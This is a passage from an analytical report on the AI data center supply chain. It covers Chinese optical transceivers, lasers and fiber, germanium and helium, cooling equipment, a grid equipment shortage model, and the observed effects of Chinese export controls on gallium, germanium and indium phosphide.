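The Chinese makers also need American customers. Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, about 12 billion yuan, and Eoptolink earns 96% of its revenue from exports. They couldn't easily sell the same modules at home, because American export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese cloud companies, whose less dense clusters mostly use slower modules. As a result, over 90% of leading Chinese makers' revenue from the fastest classes of module comes from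 overseas.

If China stopped selling transceivers, the United States could respond by stopping sales of the signal processors used in them. Chinese makers could then finish few fast transceivers for anyone, including Chinese data centers. That threat gives Beijing a reason not to start a cut-off, but carrying it out would not relieve the shortage at American sites.

It is less clear how much of the laser supply is outside China's reach. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes a network equipment vendor as saying that most lasers "come through China", but the laser makers on Counterpoint's list are American and Japanese. Both can be right if the vendor meant slower lasers, or lasers that are packaged in Chinese factories. The lasers also need indium phosphide, a semiconductor material whose export China could further restrict.

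Lasers are the input in shortest supply, even without a trade dispute. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026), which summarizes LightCounting's August report, puts demand for fast data center optics about 30% above supply. The machines that grow the thin crystal layers inside the lasers are also on back order. Lumentum's chief executive said in October that its optical devices were sold out until 2029, according to a headline shown beside 张's *康宁Q3核心销售额同比增长19%* (2026), a Chinese report on the glassmaker Corning.

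Vallo thinks the term "indium phosphide shortage" is misleading because raw wafers matter less than factories able to turn them into lasers that pass a big buyer's reliability tests. Module makers can instead use silicon photonics, which puts most of the optics on a silicon chip and feeds it light from a simpler laser. He thinks this only moves the shortage to the simpler lasers, the silicon factories and the packaging.

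### How long replacement would take

Counterpoint doesn't expect Western makers to be able to replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. The Western makers have good designs but not enough clean rooms, automated packaging or experience manufacturing at high yields. The two vendors that Fierce Network interviewed thought a rushed American operation would take two to three years to set up, and that moving the whole supply chain would take perhaps five to ten years.

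Both estimates respond to a proposed US ban on new Chinese models. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ban's backers cite fears of spying and malware, and that transceivers had escaped it as of mid-September. The vendors buy the modules and oppose the ban, so they have a reason to overstate its harm. One of them predicted that "virtually nothing" would get built in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the third of world supply that comes from outside China.

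A non-Chinese share of one third of the 42 million optical modules shipped in 2025 would be 14 million, enough for more than twenty clusters of 100,000 GPUs at 600,000 modules each. No single company could buy them all, because other buyers have contracts for most of them and the non-Chinese share of the fastest class is smaller. But a government that prioritized one project could probably secure enough modules for it. Losing Chinese modules would reduce the number of large American sites much more than the size of the largest one.

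Price wouldn't prevent a switch to American-made equipment. The first vendor said customers expect to pay 5 to 7% more for it, while manufacturers expect to charge about 25% more. At the Bernstein prices given earlier, all the network equipment for a one-gigawatt site costs about $4.6 billion. A 25% premium on every item would add $1.1 billion, or about 3% of the cost of the site.

Replacement has also begun without a ban. Cloud companies used to buy from two or three optical suppliers and now buy from five to seven. Applied Optoelectronics, a small Texas company, will supply an unnamed cloud company with 800-gigabit modules from December 2026 through 2030 for at least about $1.5 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes*. The contract requires domestic manufacturing. Each new supplier must pass the buyer's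 tests before it can ship in volume, which is part of why the change takes years.

### Optics built into the switch

Co-packaged optics, a new design, puts the parts that turn electrical signals into light next to the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. The signal then crosses millimeters of copper instead of centimeters, which cuts the optical connection's power use by up to 75%. Linear pluggable optics, a simpler change, keeps the plug-in module but leaves out its signal processor, so the switch chip has to do that processing.

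Broadcom and Nvidia are leading the work on co-packaged optics, which would make module assembly, China's strength, less important. Switches would still need lasers and fiber, though, and TrendForce expects that curbs on Chinese optics could reach built-in optical parts too, which suggests that Chinese firms would supply some of them. Removing the signal processor would make Chinese makers less dependent on American firms, at least for short links.

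Co-packaged optics will not help soon. Yole expects them to have no material effect on sales of plug-in modules for three years. Balla (2026) reports in *Key takeaways and trends from the OFC 2026 conference* that the consultancy CRU expects adoption to pick up in 2029 and 2030. Repairs are also harder. A technician can swap a failed transceiver in two minutes, but a failure in co-packaged optics may mean replacing the whole switch, so the owner would need costlier spares on site.

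### Fiber

Fiber starts as a preform, a thick rod of very pure glass. A factory heats the rod and draws it into hair-thin fiber, which a cable maker bundles into cable. Van Dongen (2026), in *Optical fibre*, counts fewer than ten companies that make preforms, about twenty that draw fiber and hundreds that make cable. He is a commercial director at Prysmian, an Italian firm that does all three, and his advice that buyers ask who made the fiber in their cable serves its commercial interest. But CRU also finds the bottleneck at the preform. Ali (2026), in *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens*, adds that many Chinese preform makers are close to capacity, excluding idle plants, which take months to restart.

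IEEE ComSoc's *How will fiber and equipment vendors meet the increased demand for fiber* (2025) lists the main makers of fiber and cable as Corning and CommScope in the United States, Prysmian in Italy, Sumitomo Electric and Fujikura in Japan, Sterlite in India and YOFC in China. China has over 60% of the world market and about 70% of capacity, according to a *People's Daily* article summarized by Chinascope (2026). *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper and the article praises Chinese manufacturers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

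Data centers used less than 5% of the world's fiber in 2024, and CRU projects that their share will reach 30% by 2027. An AI data center needs about 36 times as much fiber as ordinary server racks, according to the head of Sterlite's optical business, which sells fiber. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026) reports both figures and gives 18 to 24 months as the time needed to build new preform capacity. Some of the new cables contain more than 13,000 fibers. Ribbon cable, which packs fibers side by side, takes over a year to arrive in the United States, partly because most of the special machinery is in Japan.

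Published prices and lead times vary with the buyer and the product:

- Ordinary lead times have grown from 8 to 12 weeks to more than 20, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group said in Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers flex fiber muscle as telcos watch supply lines shift* (2026).
- Fiber that meets the made-in-America rules for federal broadband grants takes more than 50 weeks.
- The spot price could average 2.8 to more than five times its 2025 level in 2026, and the shortage may last until at least 2028. Those estimates come from the network operator RETN, by way of EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026).

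The United States has too little capacity to make preforms and draw fiber. CRU reports that this capacity is fully used, and American cable makers fill the gap with bare fiber from India, Japan and China. Losing the Chinese supply would worsen the shortage for all American cable makers.

A fiber shortage would affect the largest AI companies least. Fiber makes up 2 to 3% of what owners spend on a data center apart from the computing equipment, according to *Beyond compute* (Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), an article by McKinsey consultants. Because fiber is such a small part of their costs, these companies can outbid a rural broadband company many times over. The big buyers are also paying for factories. According to TelecomTV's *Fibre makers ride the AI wave*, Meta signed a $6 billion supply agreement with Corning in January, and Corning promised in May, as part of a deal with Nvidia,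 to raise its American fiber capacity by more than half. Most of that capacity won't open before 2027. Until it does, fiber is a bottleneck mainly for telephone and broadband companies.

### Germanium and helium

Manufacturers add germanium to the glass core of optical fiber so that light bends inward instead of leaking out. Fiber is the largest use of germanium in the United States, and China is the element's leading producer. *Germanium*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Tolcin 2026), lists substitutes for it in electronics and infrared lenses but none in fiber.

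China's December 2024 ban on germanium exports to the United States was less dangerous for fiber plants than it looked, because they use germanium dioxide and germanium tetrachloride, not the metal. China supplied 41% of American imports of the metal from 2021 to 2024, but the dioxide came mostly from Belgium (57%) and Canada (37%). After the ban, metal imports fell by two thirds in 2025, to 7,000 kilograms. Dioxide imports rose by 55% to 17,000 kilograms, and the average price of dioxide roughly doubled to $2,500 a kilogram. Tolcin thinks buyers were probably stocking up on dioxide ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

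Belgium is also one of the biggest buyers of Chinese germanium, so some of the Belgian dioxide may start out in China. Nobody can check this from public figures, because most producers don't report their output and the US Geological Survey has published no estimate of American consumption since 2021. American germanium imports cost about $66 million in 2025, and an AI company could pay many times that if the supply existed.

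Fiber plants also use helium, which cools the glass quickly as they draw it. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until March 2026, when it stopped after Iran attacked its main gas export complex, as Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. Chipmakers and medical imaging centers get priority when helium runs short, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin*, so fiber plants should have been among the first to suffer. Corning nevertheless called the effect on its business minimal. Even the chipmakers that had reported thin stocks didn't appear to be running out ten weeks later, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*. The United States and Canada together produce 46% of the world's helium, so helium is a smaller worry for American fiber makers than for Asian ones.

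### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can connect two or more sites by fiber and train one model across them. Google did this with Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. The model's December 2023 technical report describes training on Google's own AI chips in several data centers. Each large block of chips held whole copies of the model, so the blocks only had to exchange gradients, and they all trained in step. The report gave no distances between the data centers.

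The distance between sites adds little delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a message between sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes about 10 milliseconds to make a round trip. Link capacity matters more. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. For two sites to swap gradients in one second, the link must carry 16 terabits per second each way. Twenty channels of 800 gigabits per second would be enough, and one pair of fibers can carry that many over a moderate distance. Owners want much more than this because they also move training data and checkpoints and need spare capacity.

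Software can reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with the others', so a slower link is enough and training can continue through a brief outage. The original tests used small models, and if the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, each step may improve the model less.

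Long-distance fiber takes years to arrange. Zayo, an American network company, plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030, more than 8,000 of them with Nvidia, and its network chief says such construction takes "years of planning, permitting and materials", according to Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning*. RETN now starts coordinating two to five years before a remote site opens, up from one to two years. RETN finds that 80 to 90% of AI companies' requests are for private links or dark fiber, which is installed fiber that the customer lights with its own equipment. Verizon announced a deal of this kind with Google worth over $1 billion. Foreign governments have little control over these routes, but the equipment at the ends includes the same scarce lasers and signal chips.

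Splitting a training run between two sites makes the owner less dependent on either site's power supply but more dependent on the fiber between them. If two equal sites share a run and either one site or the link fails for ten days, the owner can continue from a checkpoint at a working site at about half speed, losing about five days. A ten-day power outage at a single site of the same total size would delay the run by ten days.

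However, the split run can fail at either site or on the link between them. If each has a 1% chance of such a failure during the run, the expected delay is 0.15 days, compared with 0.10 for the single site, even though splitting halves the worst delay. A second fiber route removes most of the added risk, which is one reason owners pay for more than one route.

### Who makes the cooling equipment

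Zegeye and colleagues put the limit for efficient air cooling at about 50 kilowatts per rack, which the densest training racks far exceed. A different group of companies makes each piece of equipment that carries heat outdoors from a liquid-cooled rack.

| Equipment | What it does | Some of the main makers | What it needs to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Take heat from the chips into a liquid | Asia Vital Components, Auras, Cooler Master (Taiwan) | Clean coolant |
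| Coolant distribution units | Pump the coolant and pass its heat to the building's water loop | Vertiv (US), Schneider Electric (France), Delta (Taiwan) | Electricity |
| Chillers | Cool the water loop by refrigeration | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls (US), Daikin (Japan) | Electricity, a little refrigerant |
| Cooling towers | Release heat by evaporating water | SPX, Baltimore Aircoil, Evapco (US) | Water, electricity |
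| Dry coolers | Release heat to outdoor air | Güntner, Kelvion (Germany) | Electricity |

Zegeye and colleagues expect spending on liquid cooling to grow from $2–3 billion in 2025 to $15–17 billion in 2030. At that rate of 45 to 50% a year, makers of cold plates and distribution units would have to double their output about every two years. In the same forecast, the market for chillers, towers and dry coolers grows more slowly, from $3–5 billion to $12–14 billion.

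The forecast's yearly figures for air cooling, liquid cooling and heat rejection add up to about $150 billion between 2025 and 2030 if growth is steady, but the article gives a total of $220 billion for cooling. The forecast also divides spending by type of equipment, not by country, so it doesn't show how much any government controls.

### Could anyone cut off the supply of cooling?

Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers are the least likely to be chokepoints. Factories have made them for decades for offices, hospitals and chemical plants, and several American, Japanese and European companies compete to sell each type. An AI company that needs a chiller quickly can outbid other buyers, or use a design without chillers if its chips accept warm coolant.

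Cold plates are more specialized, because each has to fit a particular chip, and the leading Taiwanese makers have some of their factories in China. But a cold plate is a machined block of copper with fine channels, and a new supplier would have less to learn than a new maker of fast lasers. A supply cut-off would probably delay buyers by months. This estimate is weaker than the one about transceivers, because it is based on who the makers are and how hard cold plates are to make, not on measured market shares or lead times.

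Refrigerant is made from the mineral fluorspar, and China mines more than half of the world's output. But a chiller keeps its refrigerant in a sealed circuit, so a running site needs only enough to replace leaks. The supply is more fragile for two-phase cooling, in which the coolant boils on the chip. 3M was a leading maker of these coolants, which belong to a family of chemicals called PFAS. In 2022 it decided to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Most AI sites avoid the problem by using water mixed with an antifreeze such as propylene glycol, which many companies sell.

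Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that removed one gigawatt of heat through cooling towers would use about 420 kilograms of water a second, or 36 million liters a day. Such a site would depend on a local utility for water, unlike one with closed cooling loops.

Cooling is mainly a risk to daily operations. Chips slow down or switch off within minutes when coolant stops flowing, and accidents have shown that a single failure can cause a wide outage. These failures usually come from a broken part or a loss of power at the site. If a foreign supplier refused to ship chillers, new data halls would be delayed, but existing ones would keep running.

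## Models of what a trade cut-off would do

Market shares don't show how much less equipment American buyers would get if some sellers stopped supplying them. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, tried to calculate this for the whole US grid in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. In their model, fast growth in demand leaves the country 28.5% short of the grid equipment it needs in 2030. A 70% cut in materials from less reliable trading partners raises the shortage to 36.2%, so nearly four fifths of that larger shortage would occur even with trade intact. They don't predict which buyers would get the scarce equipment, which would matter more than the total to a company building a record-size site.

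### From electricity demand to tons of metal

The model covers transformers, uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), electric car chargers, and the inverters and converters that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. It leaves out switchgear, cooling and network equipment.

Yao and Dvorkin estimate how much equipment the country needs each year by multiplying forecasts of new power plants, data centers and electric cars by fixed ratios. Each gigawatt of new generating capacity needs 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformers: 1.1 at the power plant, 2.25 on the transmission network and 2.32 in local distribution. Each gigawatt of data center demand needs about 1.25 GVA more transformers at the site, plus 1.37 GVA of UPS equipment.

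One GVA (1,000 MVA) is close to a gigawatt, but a shortage of 270 GVA is much less serious than 270 GW of missing power. Electricity passes through several transformers on its way to the user, and the model counts the capacity of each. The transformer part of the shortage, 107 GVA, is about what 19 GW of new power plants would need.

Old equipment also needs replacing. The model estimates how much of it has failed by a given age:

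share failed by age t = 1 − exp[−(t ÷ α)^β]

Here α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. With the model's optimistic values for transformers (α = 49.6 years, β = 4.6), about 9% have failed by age 30 and 65% by age 50. For every 100 GVA of transformers installed in 1990, utilities would have to replace about 2.9 GVA in 2030. Half of UPS equipment fails within nine years, so many data centers that opened in the early 2020s will be buying replacements around 2030.

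Yao and Dvorkin then convert capacity into weights of steel and copper, using manufacturers' product declarations and published inventories of parts. A grid transformer contains about 1,030 kilograms of steel and 66 kilograms of copper per MVA. A data center transformer contains less than half as much steel per MVA but four times as much copper. On these figures, the transformers for one gigawatt of new generation contain about 5,800 tons of steel and 375 tons of copper.

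The estimate of how much metal is available comes from EXIOBASE, a database of what each industry in each country buys from the others. EXIOBASE has no entry for transformers, only a broad category for electrical machinery, so Yao and Dvorkin assign 4.6% of that category to grid equipment, based on US manufacturing surveys. They then add up the inputs that each dollar of output needs directly (a table A), the inputs needed to make those inputs (A²), and so on back through the supply chain. They convert the dollars to tons using customs records of value and weight. In this estimate, the United States itself supplies about 79% of the steel, 75% of the aluminum and 61% of the copper by 2030, but only about 21% of the nickel and manganese.

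Finally, an optimization program divides each year's metal among the types of equipment. It first allocates metal for as many complete sets as possible, with every type in proportion, because a solar inverter is useless without a transformer to connect it. Any metal left over goes to grid transformers, then to equipment for power plants and batteries, and last to data centers and car chargers. The shortage is the demand still unmet.

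### The results, and a mix-up in the reporting

There is enough metal in 2025 and 2026. Shortages begin in 2027, when copper runs out, and stay moderate until 2030. In the high-growth case, the gap grows from about 63 GVA in 2029 to 270 GVA in 2030. Much of that increase comes from demand, which rises by almost half between those years even in the moderate case. The headline figures are therefore for the worst year, and a delay of a year or two in building power plants would change them a lot.

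| Case, 2030 | Transformer shortage | Shortage of all equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | None | 120 GVA (16.0%) |
| High growth | 107 GVA (14.5%) | 270 GVA (28.5%) |
| High growth, 70% trade cut | 185 GVA (25.0%) | 343 GVA (36.2%) |
| High growth, 10% fewer transformers needed | 33 GVA (5.0%) | 194 GVA (22.3%) |

In the high-growth scenario, electricity demand rises 2.8% a year instead of 1.8%, and developers finish every data center now in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. The trade cut removes 70% of the metal from countries outside NATO, the other formal US allies, the North American partners and neutral states such as Switzerland. China and Russia are among the countries cut.

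Transformers bear the whole effect of the trade cut, even though the program favors them, because the other equipment is already 78% short and has little supply left to cut. The last row represents sensors that track a transformer's temperature so that operators can safely load it more heavily. In the model, these sensors save 76 GVA, slightly more than the 73 GVA lost to the trade cut.

These figures are from Yao and Dvorkin's preprint. *Cell Reports Sustainability* published the study in November, and press reports of it give different numbers. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the United States could be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of "other" critical equipment, or 25% and 36% short after a trade disruption. With modest growth, the article reports enough transformers but a 16% shortage of other equipment.

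The transformer figures match the preprint. The figures for other equipment match the preprint's totals for all equipment, including transformers: 16.0%, 28.5% (rounded up) and 36.2%. The most likely explanation is that somebody relabeled the totals. If so, the shortage of other equipment in the high-growth case is 78%, not the reported 30%, and it falls to 76% after the trade cut. A real change between the versions is possible, but the new figures would have to match the old totals by coincidence.

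Dvorkin also went somewhat further than the preprint when he told Newsweek that transformer shortages are likely by 2030 "even without the most aggressive power demand growth" (Trapnell 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). The preprint's moderate case has no transformer shortage in 2030, but a shortage does appear at some growth level between its two growth cases, which may be what he meant.

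### Metal as a stand-in for factories

The model measures metal because manufacturers keep most data about their factories private. It assumes that if enough copper and steel reach the industry, factories can turn them into equipment.

That assumption did not hold in 2025. The model has no shortage that year, but Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply was 30% below demand for power transformers and 10% below for distribution transformers, according to Energy Central's *Grid transformers face significant supply deficits, says Wood Mackenzie*. The metal was available, but orders had overwhelmed American manufacturers, Wood Mackenzie concluded, as reported in E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Yao and Dvorkin accept that real deliveries may be lower than the metal would allow. An earlier model for planning new power plants, from Yao, Bernstein and Dvorkin's *Generation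 Expansion Planning with Upstream Supply Chain Constraints* (2025), does include factory limits and lead times.

An error of less than half a percentage point in the 4.6% share can also change the projected shortage by more than the cut-off does. In the surveys, the share ranged from 4.15% to 4.99% between 2012 and 2021. With the low value, the 2030 shortage is 36.7% before any trade dispute, slightly worse than the shortage with the trade cut at the central value. With the high value, it is 21.4%.

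The preprint's copper figures are also hard to reconcile. The model's 2030 supply of 632 GVA of transformers would contain about 42,000 tons of copper at 66 kilograms per MVA, but the preprint lists 9,200 tons for all grid equipment that year. Either the optimization uses a larger supply figure or one of the numbers is wrong, so the finding that copper runs out first deserves some caution.

The model is poorly suited to studying a Chinese cut-off because the ten materials it tracks do not include gallium, lithium or graphite. It also treats steel as a single material with a 79% American share, although North America makes only about half of the special steel it needs for transformer cores. Its equations leave out finished equipment from abroad, such as the Chinese transformers that some data center developers buy, so a halt in those sales could hurt particular buyers while barely changing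 the model's result.

The model has no prices or stockpiles. In a real copper shortage the price would rise, and some buyers would use less or switch to aluminum. The US national laboratory PNNL (2025) describes a model of materials and power plants in which scarcity does affect prices. In its scenario of a shift to low-carbon energy, limits on materials cut investment by 21.4% and raised prices by 34 to 71%. The two models cover different scenarios, so their figures aren't comparable, but PNNL's approach is closer to how a shortage affects buyers.

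### What RAND adds

RAND starts from AI data centers instead of the national grid, and examines how weak supply chains affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It agrees with Yao and Dvorkin that building power plants won't be enough if the equipment that connects them arrives late. It also warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, which would affect both existing and planned sites.

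The Johns Hopkins ratios assume that electricity crosses the transmission and distribution networks, so a gigawatt of data center demand needs about 6.9 GVA of transformers between the power plant and the computer halls. They leave out on-site and off-grid power, which RAND also covers. A gas plant beside the data center needs transformers only at the plant and the halls, about 2.35 GVA per gigawatt, or a third as much.

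A large part of the planned capacity may take this route. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports a RAND estimate that US plans to 2030 include 151 GW connected to the grid in the usual way and 149 GW on the customer's side of the meter. RAND discounts both figures for projects that developers won't complete. Even so, if close to half of the new capacity is on site, national ratios overstate how many transformers AI companies need. Some of these sites will want a full grid connection later, so on-site power would only postpone part of the demand.

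### Who gets the scarce units

The Johns Hopkins model puts data centers last in line for equipment. Even with moderate growth, they get half of the transformers and about a third of the UPS equipment they need in 2027. Yao and Dvorkin chose this order to protect the grid, and they warn that it is not a market forecast. Dvorkin expects the market to allocate equipment in nearly the opposite order. He told Tuddenham that transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and asked whether that would be a small utility or a big data center company.

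A higher copper price would add very little to what an AI company pays for a data center. On the model's figures, the site transformers and UPS equipment for a one-gigawatt data center contain about 450 tons of copper. At $15,000 a ton, that copper costs less than $7 million, while the whole site costs about $38 billion. If copper became ten times as expensive, the cost of the site would rise by less than 0.2%.

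Electricity is a much bigger expense, and developers have reason to overpay for it too. Newkirk and colleagues found solar and battery systems cheapest overall in most of the country because they start sooner, though they are rarely cheapest per kilowatt-hour. The study's average savings from direct current imply an electricity price of about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what large American customers usually pay.

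Today, large utilities can sometimes use their buying power to move up the queue, while smaller ones can't, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid*. AI companies have more to spend than any utility.

A single site also needs little of the national supply. A two-gigawatt campus built in 2030, during the trade cut in the high-growth case, would need about 14 GVA of transformers if it took all its power from the grid. That is 2.5% of the 554 GVA still available that year in the model. With on-site power, the campus would need less than 1%. All of the largest training sites could open on time even with a national shortage of 25%.

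The same reasoning doesn't extend to the whole industry. Tuddenham reports that data centers could account for as much as two thirds of the shortage. Equipment inside data centers makes up at most 15% of the missing capacity in the high-growth case, even with car chargers included, so the rest of the data centers' share must be power plant and grid equipment to serve them. If data centers cause most of the shortage, AI companies can't escape it simply by outbidding utilities, because they would also be bidding against one another. A cut-off would therefore slow the growth of the industry's total computing capacity, much of which runs finished models for customers, before it stopped the largest training runs.

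The delays to American data centers are compatible with the outbidding argument, because a company can pay to get equipment ahead of other buyers even if total supply doesn't increase. Big technology companies planned to spend more than $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found little delay at the largest companies.

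Outbidding other buyers has limits. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a transformer built for one high-voltage system rarely fits another, so a rich buyer usually can't take over a unit that a factory has nearly finished for someone else. The buyer has to buy an earlier production slot and still wait for the factory to build the transformer. Smaller standard units are easier to redirect.

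Some materials also cannot be bought at any price, as Golden argues of gallium. The Johns Hopkins model omits gallium. Copper is the first metal to run out in that model, but an AI company could still get it.

The losing bidders would mostly be utilities and their customers. Dvorkin told Trapnell that households pay the premiums through their bills, and that old transformers kept past their intended life fail more often. A data center that gets its transformers but draws power from the same grid would then face more outages years after the cut-off began.

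## What happened when states restricted trade

Yao and Dvorkin had to assume how much supply a trade cut-off would remove, and their model leaves out prices and so how buyers would react to them. Actual restrictions give some evidence on both. Since 2023, China has limited sales of gallium, germanium and indium phosphide, while the United States has raised tariffs on imports and drafted a ban on Chinese optical transceivers. Prices usually rose within months. Supply stopped only where buyers had no other source, and the country imposing the restriction often bore part of the cost.

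### Gallium and germanium

China began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. *Chained to China*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report, lists the measure as retaliation for American chip controls. On December 3, 2024, after another round of chip controls, China issued Announcement No. 46. It banned sales of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to the US military. It also banned nearly all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and outlawed re-exports to the United States through other countries, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

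Under licensing alone, the price of ordinary gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, *Gallium* (2025). *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) reports that after the ban, the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times the price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

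Germanium prices also rose outside China and fell inside it. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* put the American price above $4,000 a kilogram in August 2025, after a rise of a third in three months, which implies about $3,000 in May. The price inside China was $2,041, 23% below its October 2024 peak. Chinese producers selling at home were therefore getting about half of what American buyers paid.

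The ban named only the United States, but to stop re-exports China also had to restrict exports to other countries, and these fell too. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 in 2025, according to USGS (2026). By mid-2025, exporters were waiting more than three months for a license. Traders told Argus (2025), which tracks commodity prices, that Beijing had probably become stricter after reports of smuggling to the United States.

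American manufacturers coped better than this suggests. The figures below come from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the next edition of the Geological Survey's summary. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Imports of gallium arsenide wafers (kg, gross weight) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
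| Reported consumption of gallium (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Average import price of the metal (per kg) | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the year of the ban, and consumption didn't fall. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, concludes that China raised American costs but gained no lasting leverage. Buyers turned to Japan, Germany and Canada, and American factories made more of their own wafers. Some buyers also seem to have stocked up early, as China's share of American gallium arsenide imports jumped from under 1% to 79% in November 2024, the month before the ban.

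That conclusion holds for 2025 but is weaker for later years. Hart and Funaiole point out that most of the countries that replaced China as suppliers recover gallium from chip factory waste, and that this gallium originally came from China. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said that a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth. Wafer imports also fell by more than a quarter in 2025, so at least some users had to buy elsewhere or go without. New gallium plants outside China won't reach full output before mid-2027, about four years after the first controls.

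AI companies could afford gallium even at its record price, at which all the gallium that American manufacturers use in a year would cost about $35 million. That amount is only about 2% of China's output, so a small leak could meet much of the demand. S&P Global quotes experts who say that gallium and germanium kept reaching the United States through third countries after the 2023 controls, and in July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were shipping mislabeled gallium. A ban on transformer steel, which buyers need by the thousand tons, would be harder to evade.

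### A suspension that changed little

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce at Busan in October 2025, and in November China suspended its ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the United States for one year. The White House described the deal as the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But China's 2023 licensing rules stayed in force, and little gallium reached American buyers. AXT, an American company that makes semiconductor wafers in China, said in its fourth-quarter 2025 results that China had still approved no exports of gallium arsenide to American customers.

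Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons. The ministry may have a backlog, though that explanation becomes less convincing every month. Beijing may want to keep gallium out of American radars and missiles, to favor Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, or to keep a bargaining tool. Chinese chipmakers now pay much less for gallium than their foreign rivals, just as data centers are starting to need more gallium nitride power electronics.

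On November 24, 2026, three days before the suspension was due to lapse, China extended it to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that the clause on military buyers remains in force. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the two-month extension roughly matches the current term of the trade truce. As of December 2026, an American buyer can therefore legally obtain Chinese gallium if Beijing grants a license, but cannot count on being able to do so after January.

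### Indium phosphide

Many of the fast lasers in optical transceivers start as wafers of indium phosphide. In February 2025 China began requiring export licenses for these wafers, some of the chemicals used to make them and the production technology (Zhou 2026, *The Material Crunch*). The commission lists this control as retaliation for American tariffs of the same month. The control applies to exports to every country, and indium was not among the minerals the White House listed in its account of the Busan deal.

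Before the control, AXT made 30 to 40% of the world's indium phosphide wafers and Japan's Sumitomo made 40 to 60%, according to Huxiu's *磷化铟衬底价格暴涨250% 国产6英寸技术突破改写供应链格局* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the industry. AXT received its first export permits only in late June 2025, and it sold $3.6 million of indium phosphide that quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, it sold a record $30.7 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

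Huxiu reports that the price of a high-grade wafer rose from $800 to between $2,300 and $2,500 in a little over a year. That is an increase of about 200%, not the 250% in its headline. Huxiu also reports that the world needed about two million wafers in 2025 but could make only 600,000 to 700,000. The shortage can't have been that large, because shipments of fast data center modules grew by more than 80% that year. The demand figure probably includes orders that buyers placed with several suppliers at once.

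Licensing explains only part of the rise in indium phosphide (InP) prices. The shortage continued even when AXT was selling more than ever, which suggests that licensing was not the main cause. China approved a new batch of exports in late May 2026, but suppliers said the relief was limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). By August, China had eased some controls, but wafers were still severely short because data centers were moving to faster optics (Liu, 2026, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*). Supply was still tight on November 26 (Uko, 2026, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*). AI demand alone would probably have raised prices a great deal.

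Buyers adapted by paying early, as when Coherent agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million to reserve wafer capacity for three years (Wang, 2026, *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*). Coherent also had reason to seek political help. Its chief executive joined a US business delegation barely a week after the company warned investors of a shortage (Chen and Mo, 2026, *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*).

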